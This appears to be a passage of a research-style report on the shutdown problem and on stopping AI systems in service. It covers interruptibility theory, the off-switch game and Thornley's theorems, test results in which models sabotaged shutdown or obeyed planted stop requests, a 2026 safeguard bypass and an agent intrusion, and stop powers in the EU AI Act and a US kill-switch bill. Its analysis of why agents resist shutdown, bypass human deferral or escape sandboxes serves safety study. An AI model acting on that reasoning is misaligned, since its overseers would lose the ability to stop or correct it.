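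Even exact compensation gives the system no reason to protect the button. If the button breaks and repairing it takes any effort, an indifferent system leaves it broken, whereas a corrigible one should tend to repair it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sees some promise in the approach but notes that the 2015 paper itself found several ways such systems fail to be reliably shutdownable.

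### Learners that ignore interruptions

Compensation suits a system whose goals the designers can write down. Many AI systems instead acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to repeat those that earn more reward. Such a program can begin to avoid interruptions without planning to.

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong illustrated this in 2016 with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Suppose sorting earns 6 points and fetching earns 10. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person stops the robot outside and brings it back in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside then average 5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes fetched. By the same process, a robot that always got an easy, high-scoring job after an interruption could learn to seek interruptions.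 A robot may even discover that it can disable the stop button, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

Orseau and Armstrong showed that the outcome depends on how the learner updates its estimates. Of two standard algorithms, Sarsa values a step by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the action taken next. When a person turns the robot back, the next action is "return indoors", which earns nothing, so the estimate for going outside gradually falls to 5. Q-learning instead adds the estimated value of the best action available next, whether or not the robot takes it. The best action outside is still to fetch a box, so the estimate stays at 10, provided the robot completes enough trips to learn what a box is worth.

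"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a learner as safely interruptible if interruptions do not keep it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. Q-learning already has this property, and Sarsa has it after a simple change. According to MIRI, the paper's proof extends to idealised agents that no real computer could run.

The result assumes that an interruption temporarily replaces the learner's action. If the robot's data instead record that going outside led to the state "switched off", Q-learning treats this as a fact about the world and lowers the value it assigns to going outside. The result also covers only what a learner learns from interruptions. A language model can learn from ordinary text that shutdown ends a task, even if no one has ever interrupted it.

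### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach, in which the robot benefits from leaving the switch alone because it learns from the human's decision. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know whether the action it is considering would help or harm them. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

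Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always decides correctly allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, the robot gets the 10 less often and sometimes gets the −20:

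0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

Deferring therefore remains the best choice until e exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43, after which the robot does better to switch itself off. The picture changes if the robot is more confident that the action is good:

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs with probability e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
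| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 − 14e |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e |

The more confident robot does better by acting than by deferring once the human's error rate, e, exceeds 1/10.5, or about 0.095, so a human who is right nine times out of ten is no longer reliable enough. Most of the loss comes from needless stops. At an error rate of 0.1, stopping good actions reduces the average payoff by 0.95, while allowing bad ones reduces it by only 0.1. The robot bypasses the human for much the same reason that a machinist disables a worn door switch that keeps halting the lathe.

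Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for the robot than its alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad. If the robot is certain which it will be, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing from the human's decision, so any chance that the human will err is enough to make it act without deferring.

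They also considered a more realistic human, who errs less often when more is at stake. The probability that this human allows an action worth U is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 5, the human wrongly stops about 12% of the actions worth +10 but allows fewer than 2% of those worth −20. Deferring is then worth 8.35 to the confident robot, slightly less than the 8.5 from acting. So even a supervisor who catches nearly every harmful action can lose the robot's cooperation by being too cautious about the good ones.

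Sometimes the robot should bypass the human. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot may bypass the human when it should defer. If it puts the chance of a good action at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, and the human errs one time in ten, the robot acts and loses 2 on average, whereas deferring would have gained 4.6.

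The result depends on a robot that aims to benefit the human, is suitably unsure how to do so, and faces a human who decides well enough. A robot with some other goal learns nothing useful from the human's decision. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that it depends on only five statistics. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to longer sequences of decisions, where the incentive to defer comes from learned rewards instead of uncertainty about the human's goals.

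The uncertainty has to survive the robot's training, which is not guaranteed. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) simulated 1,000 robots that each learned from 30 imperfect human choices. When the robots kept only a single best estimate of the human's preferences, none deferred to the human. The paper also criticises the common practice of training language models on forced choices between two answers. A person who finds the answers impossible to compare may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and so look less reliable than they are. This weakens the case for deferring to them.

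### Thornley's theorems

The off-switch game assumes that the robot has the right aim. The philosopher Elliott Thornley dropped that assumption and considered any agent consistent enough to be useful. In his version of the shutdown problem, an agent should shut down when someone presses a button, should not prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proved three theorems that show how hard it is to meet all these demands together.

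According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown 0, and that someone will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone but only 0.1 if the agent interferes. Interfering then has the higher expected value, 9 compared with 5. The theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, favours better chances of better outcomes, and cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

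An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the second theorem suggests that such agents are rare. It assumes completeness: for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers from 0 to 5 facts in a run that is either short or long. A useful agent prefers more facts to fewer when the run length is the same. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run. At most six of the 36 pairs of short and long runs are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a reason to influence the button.

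The third theorem concerns agents that will make sacrifices to prevent a shutdown. A useful agent should be patient enough to give up discovering 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow. If a shutdown tonight would keep it from discovering those 101 facts, and it sees no value in an extra day on which it discovers nothing, the same preference makes it willing to give up 50 facts today to prevent the shutdown. More patient agents will give up more. This theorem also requires the agent's preferences to be complete and consistent.

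Since the theorems are valid, a designer must build an agent that violates at least one of the conditions and still does useful work. The most obvious approach is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts this can give real assurance, because training can only penalise the forms of interference that someone has thought of. The agent may learn narrow aversions instead of a general one, or an aversion too weak to deter it from an unusually good opportunity.

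Thorstad replies that the theorems leave out the shutdown request itself. A dog may prefer to keep something disgusting in its mouth and still drop it when told to. A person's request to shut down is likewise evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that gives weight to people's wishes will not treat obeying and disobeying as equivalent. This is a good objection to any claim that the theorems alone predict resistance. But it assumes that training has already given the agent some respect for human wishes, and Thornley worries that nobody can yet check how far that respect extends. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of always doing what people want and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. The theorems do not settle this disagreement, because they show what follows from certain preferences, not which preferences training produces.

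In his own research, Thornley tries to drop completeness. He proposes an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length, so that it never has a reason to make its run longer or shorter. He and his colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid while choosing at random among the available run lengths, and the agents learned to do this almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that such an agent passes up coins it could collect. In his example, an agent can extend its run from two steps to five and collect more coins. An ordinary agent always does so, but the trained agent does so only about half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. The loss would probably matter less where people, not the agent, decide how long it runs.

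### Strict priority for the stop

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a stop command the same precedence in an AI system's preferences that an emergency stop has on a machine. They first explain why a large bonus for obedience is not enough.

Suppose each task is worth up to 10 and obeying a shutdown instruction earns a bonus of 25. With one task left, the system scores higher by obeying. With three left, it can earn 30 by ignoring the instruction and carrying on. Raising the bonus to 1,000 still leaves the same problem when 101 or more tasks remain. An infinite bonus would always outweigh the tasks, but infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 6, so the system could no longer rank a task worth 10 above one worth 6.

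The solution is for the system to rank its options first by whether they comply with the current shutdown instruction, and to compare the value of the tasks only among options that tie. No amount of useful work can then outweigh the instruction. If the person has not asked for a shutdown, staying on has the same priority, so the system has no reason to switch itself off either.

Training might not produce such an ordering. If the examples of human choices don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the system learns a blanket preference for staying on or for shutting down, whichever was more common in the examples. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the priority in and learning only the value of the tasks, but they leave open how to do this in a real system.

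The proposal assumes a clear instruction and surroundings that can handle the stop. The paper compares this to disconnecting an aircraft's autopilot, which is safe because a qualified pilot is there to take over. The Ethiopian 737 MAX crashed even though it had qualified pilots on board, which shows how hard that assumption is to meet.

Strict priority also raises a problem about time, which the paper acknowledges it does not address. If the priority covers only instructions already given, the system may still gain by making sure that nobody gives one. If it also covers future instructions, even a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance that a later stop will succeed outranks all useful work, and the system might do nothing but check its own switch.

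### An AI whose first goal is to shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an AI system whose primary goal is to shut down. Its secondary goal is useful work, which it pursues if it can't shut itself down. Jarryd Martin and colleagues had discussed such systems in 2016, and Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson later developed the idea in more detail.

The design puts a shutdown button between two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments meant to contain the system. Developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one just weak enough that any worrying ability lets the system out. For instance, if they fear that the system could gain free access to the internet, they can set up a website that triggers the shutdown when the system visits it. If they fear manipulation, they can add puzzles about human psychology that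 are easier than manipulating a person. A system without dangerous abilities stays in the inner sandbox and works, while one that has them reaches the button and shuts itself down.

Conitzer states an assumption under which developers would never create a dangerous system. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system between those two levels before they try a stronger one. That system must escape and press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems. The conclusion follows almost directly from these conditions, so the argument is mainly of interest for how many conditions it requires.

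The system might pursue shutdown in a destructive way, or delay it to finish its secondary goal. It might discover how to shut itself down only after people depend on it. But the weakest part of the assumption is probably that developers will show restraint. After an unexpected shutdown, they could strengthen the inner sandbox a little and try again, much as locomotive crews tightened the spring on a safety valve to get more power. Conitzer raises this concern himself and presents the idea as an addition to other safety methods, which seems the right way to judge it.

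### Tests on current models

All of these proposals try to shape what a system prefers rather than put the stop beyond its reach. Perez sees progress in this research but no robust solution. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some AI models interfered with their own shutdown.

How often models resist shutdown depends heavily on their instructions. In a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that a shutdown was coming. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly what complying involved, the resistance disappeared.

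Thorstad concludes that unclear requests explain much of the effect, which is plausible but incomplete. Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally take precedence, than when it was in the user's message. An emergency stop should also work even when a frightened operator words the request badly.

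*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, measured whether models comply with a request to stop, rather than whether they sabotage it. It inserted such requests into recordings of AI agents doing programming work and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed the request. But in nearly a fifth of the failures in those sessions, the model agreed to stop and then selected the option to postpone, which looks more like confusion than resistance.

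Biyani and colleagues also ran the test without signatures, and planted fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks. Here an agent should carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 show both errors of a stop:

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
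| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When models had no way to verify requests, those that obeyed most readily also tended to obey fake ones. Once it could verify them, Fable 5 went from ignoring nearly a quarter of the requests to ignoring none. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable doubt about who is asking, and an outsider could easily halt a system that gave every stop request strict priority. The comparison is rough, because the planted requests were few and used only one of the six wordings in the main test.

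These situations were artificial. The models responded to a recorded history, the benchmark tests did not run their commands, and an answer of "stop" did not show that a running program would have ended. All the tasks involved software. An agent that kept its operator from asking for a stop would have scored as fully compliant.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Benchmark transcripts with a stop request scored 0.95 and 0.98 on average. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave a separate set of transcripts from real use. The developers' sessions are therefore harder to recognise as tests, but the scores measure only what the judging models inferred, and the tested models may have inferred something different.

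Each of these percentages resembles a probability of failure on demand, but none is a base rate for ordinary use, because the researchers chose the demands and often placed the request where it conflicted with unfinished work. Estimating how often agents ignore a stop in service would require counting all the stop requests people make, including the many that presumably work and that nobody reports. The incidents of 2026 cannot be used to estimate this rate because they include only the cases that went wrong.

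## Stopping AI systems in service: the events and rules of 2026

Two cases from the summer of 2026 show how people stop AI systems outside the laboratory. In June, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdrew two models from all its customers after a US government order about foreign nationals. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, stopped an intrusion by AI agents without knowing whose they were. Perez notes that neither stop was based on a law written to govern AI.

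### The June withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. The public version, Fable 5, ran behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore cut off all users.

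According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

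The government's supporters give a different account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the version given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. He said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the bypass, and the tests were its own. But the government published no finding that would let outsiders check its version.

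The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used export regulations that allow it to impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is far from clear whether using a model remotely from abroad counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered such access.

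Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. As with the 737 MAX, service resumed after a repair, but this time no published rule had set the conditions for resuming it.

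Customers lost access to the models for nearly three weeks, though Anthropic's other models stayed available. Smaller disruptions continued afterwards because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users see these as needless stops, and the system sends the flagged requests to an older model.

That month the government also asked OpenAI, without issuing an order, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). According to Perez, OpenAI complied under protest, and the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements.

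### The July intrusion

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and responded to an intrusion carried out from start to finish by AI agents. The agents had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets.

SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face's monitoring system uses language models to pick out important security signals from routine activity, and that a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The company then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what had happened and which credentials the intruders had touched.

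It still did not know where the agents came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. The company had been testing the cyber capabilities of about 1,200 agents, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

Hugging Face could protect itself without this information because it controlled the systems under attack and had evidence that someone was using them without permission. But a company that shuts agents out this way protects only its own systems, since only the agents' operator can shut them down.

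Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, said in a statement quoted by Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* that guardrails on the hosted AI models it first tried had blocked its forensic work. Those guardrails were meant to hinder attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and ran it on its own computers.

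The July stop was narrow and based on the company's own records, but it came after the agents had obtained data and credentials. The June stop affected every customer and came before any publicly reported harm. Precautions are meant to come before harm, so the absence of harm does not by itself show that the June order was wrong. The stronger objection is that people outside the dispute could not judge whether the evidence justified the order.

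### Perez's incident study

Two events are weak evidence of what usually happens when an AI system causes harm. Perez looked for a pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, using a copy from May 2026 that includes neither of the summer's stops. Of 1,480 incidents, Perez used 80 to develop the method and analysed the other 1,400. Perez then excluded 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

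Nobody stopped the AI system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or 80%. In the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, government agencies ordered a stop 58 times, courts ordered one 41 times, and platforms or cloud providers cut off a system 34 times. A technical stop built into the system acted in only 32 cases.

The 80% figure depends on what counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot collided with a small child in a shopping mall and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, which came after a car had killed a pedestrian. It is hard to see how one rule separates the two cases.

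The 80% figure describes reported failures, most of them recent, and not AI systems in general. It is not the probability that an AI stop fails on demand, because in many of the incidents nobody tried to stop anything, and stops that prevent harm seldom get into a database of harms.

For each of the 972 incidents, the study also asked whether a stop would have been possible. In 340, someone could have stopped the system with the means and authority available but did not. In the other 632 something was missing, either the technology to stop the system or the legal or institutional authority to use or require it:

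| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| Total | 506 | 126 |

COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is an example of missing authority. American courts could have stopped using it at any time, but they kept using it for years after critics had documented its errors and racial bias, because no institution was responsible for suspending it. When a Tesla drove under a white trailer in 2016, the technology was missing instead. The car's cameras did not distinguish the trailer from the bright sky, and a regulator with more power could not have made it brake in time.

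The physical cases include chatbots, which account for 18 of the 51 technical gaps, mostly in cases of self-harm or harmful medical advice. But the pattern also holds for agentic systems, which pursue an objective over several steps with little supervision. Among these, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in five.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding, each independently reading reports on all 1,400 incidents. They agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in about 80% of the retained cases, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. Because most incidents had no stop, the models would often have agreed by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. Perez settled the disagreements by applying fixed rules and reviewing cases personally.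 Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

A more serious weakness is that the instructions told the models to classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a lack of legal authority. Perez reasoned that the main gap was the lack of a duty to remove the content, but also recorded that reliable screening beforehand was not technically feasible. Claude cited this rule in explaining 331 of the 506 cases of missing authority. Without those cases, authority would still be missing more often than technology, by 175 to 126. Counting them all as technical gaps would reverse the result, to 457 cases of missing technology and 175 of missing authority.

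The finding about informational harm therefore results largely from how Perez defined the categories. The finding about physical harm is less affected by that rule, but it is based on only 64 cases.

People stopped agentic systems in 32% of incidents and simple tools in 18%. Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted a stop. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The public record before the summer of 2026 thus contained almost none of the kind of resistance that researchers provoke in tests.

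### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring and education. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, to design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

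Article 26(5) applies to the deployer, the organisation using the system. If the deployer has reason to think that the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the supervisory authority and the provider or distributor.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank waiting patients by urgency, and a nurse presses the stop button. If the list stays on the screen in its last order, a patient whose condition worsens may wait too long. If the list disappears, the staff need to be able to rank patients themselves. The Act does not define a safe state, so the provider has to work out which of these outcomes, if either, qualifies. But the Act requires the provider to assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation and explain them in the instructions, so someone at least has to consider the question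 beforehand.

The hospital's duty covers only its own use, so other hospitals may keep using the same system until the provider or an authority acts. A national authority can order a recall, which under the Act can include disabling the system. It must evaluate the system first, and it may give the company up to 15 working days to comply. No authority has the power to operate the stop that Article 14 requires. Nobody has to confirm that a suspended system has stopped running, and the Act doesn't specify who may restart it or on what evidence.

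The deployer also has to judge the risk with limited information, because it generally cannot inspect the model and relies on the provider's instructions. Perez criticises letting the regulated company decide whether the condition for stopping has been met. One advantage is that the hospital may notice harm long before a regulator does. But the hospital has to interrupt its own work on its own suspicion, and the plant accidents show how readily people put that off.

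A single stop button is especially inadequate for AI agents, because an agent's program may run on one company's servers and call a model on another's. Shutting down the program leaves the model available to its other users, and stopping the model does not cancel commands already sent. Neither step recalls a message or payment that has already gone out. The Act can also move responsibility away from the company that controls the model, because a firm that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system becomes the provider, even if the original company still runs the model.

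The Act has a separate power for general-purpose models, which can serve many uses. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. Ignoring the demand can cost the provider 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power concerns whether the model is on the market and is not designed to stop one agent in the middle of a task.

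### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez compared the AI Act with 39 other laws, standards and commitments on AI, and found binding duties or powers to stop in only seven of the forty:

| Instrument | What it provides |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A stop function, suspension by the deployer, and withdrawal or recall |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Agencies can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
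| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The minister can order a company to cease a violation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Companies must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and agencies can require suspension |
| China, Generative AI Interim Measures | Providers must stop generating and sending illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service |
| China, Human-like Interactive AI Measures | Providers must limit or stop a service that has a major security threat |
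| California AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke a customer's licence if the customer disables required labelling |

Only the EU Act, Korea's informatization act and Vietnam's law are directed at a system in operation. The others mainly stop a service or one customer's use of it. California's rule, for example, leaves the system running for other licensees. Korea's shutdown power is the most direct, and a company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the head of any central government agency can use it, so in an emergency it may be unclear who should.

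The count slightly understates what the law provides. Thirteen of the forty instruments are American state laws on companion chatbots, all addressing much the same problem. Counting them as one would make the result seven out of 28. Another nine are technical standards or corporate commitments, most of which were never meant to be binding. But some of the seven were counted generously, since an order to cease a violation does not necessarily require switching off a system.

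American rules still leave a gap when it comes to stopping AI systems. California and New York require developers to report when a model deceives them to subvert their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but neither state gives the office that receives the report any power to interrupt the model. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not mention stopping a system.

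The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind concern delaying development or release, and none provides for halting a model already in service. Companies do sell narrower tools for stopping AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials an agent needs. Salesforce says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for services that check those credentials, because blocking them does not require the agent's cooperation, but not for anything the agent can reach by another route.

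### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. According to Perez, it was the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. A company falls under it if it operates such a system, offers it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from this technology in the previous year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. As drafted, the definitions leave out a new company with a powerful model and little revenue.

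The Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing outputs
- end users' access
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The requirement has a limit for models with downloadable weights, because a developer can switch off its own service but not the copies that other people run on their computers. The bill requires the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies release their weights, but this doesn't solve the problem.

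The bill also includes milder measures: a company could slow the system down, restrict one of its abilities, or move users to a backup or an earlier version. The sponsors' announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents this graduated framework as something the bill would establish, but the bill's text only obliges the Secretary to consider requiring it. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

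Before ordering a stop, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of incident qualify. The first is sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down. The second is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The third is a system concealing its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

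Under these triggers, the Secretary can't act on a feared incident, however likely it seems. The triggers are also very broad. Read literally, "loss of control" has no minimum level of harm, so it could include a programming agent that cheats on a minor task. The order must be proportionate, which should rule out a general shutdown in such a case.

After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance, for instance by inspection. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

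Violating the rules on emergency orders carries a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The higher fine would ruin a company that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earns $100 million a day could bear it more easily, and might prefer to pay for a few days rather than lose its customers. The Secretary can impose either fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so the fines work more by deterring violations than by being collected quickly. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for resuming service.

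### Would it have covered the summer's incidents?

The sponsors said their bill addressed the problems caused by both the June withdrawal and the July intrusion. Compared with the bill's own definitions, the two events look like this:

| Covered incident | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a shutdown instruction | No | None reported |
| At least ten deaths or $100 million in damage | No | None reported |
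| Concealment from monitoring or shutdown | No | Possibly |
| Pursuit of an unintended goal | Probably not | Yes, unless the exclusion for testing applies |

In June the government feared that people could misuse Fable 5. The reported technique got the model to do what the user asked, rather than pursue an unintended goal of its own, so on a natural reading of the bill, the Secretary could not have used it to order the withdrawal. The government would still have needed the export rules, although the sponsors criticised their use as awkward.

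Whether the July case counts as an event under the bill depends on whether it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill defines it as taking place in a controlled environment. The bill does not define "other structured testing".

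OpenAI could therefore argue that the whole episode happened during structured testing. The government could reply that the attack on Hugging Face's systems fell outside the test because those systems were never part of it. The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, and a court might well adopt it. But the text is ambiguous, and a company facing a fine of $20 million a day would have a strong incentive to dispute that reading.

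The exclusion makes sense because developers provoke dangerous behaviour in tests so that they can correct it, and they would have a reason to test less if every such result counted as an incident. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so whoever wrote it probably wasn't thinking of a test that harmed an outsider.

Even on the broader reading, the bill would not have stopped the intrusion. The Secretary must address an order to the responsible company, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had halted it. The bill would have been more useful afterwards, because an order would have required OpenAI to preserve evidence and let officials check whether it complied.

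### Supporters and critics

The strongest argument for the bill is that someone should confirm that a stop works, and settle who may order it, before an emergency. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the groups supporting the bill, pointed out that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that control also helps business, because customers will trust agents that developers can monitor and stop. The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. That shows the idea is popular, though pollsters seldom mention the harm a mistaken shutdown would cause when they ask such a question.

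Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when using it is justified. The bill names the Secretary as the person who decides. It lists options for what the switch turns off, and when using it is justified depends on how the Secretary reads "loss of control".

Giving the decision to a political official creates a risk of wrongful stops. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court when the June order arrived, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. This doesn't prove that the government acted in bad faith, but a company in that position would want an independent assessment before a shutdown, and the bill doesn't provide one. The bill does let a company seek reconsideration and go to court, which is more than the June letter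 is known to have offered, but the company might lose many of its customers before a judge ruled.

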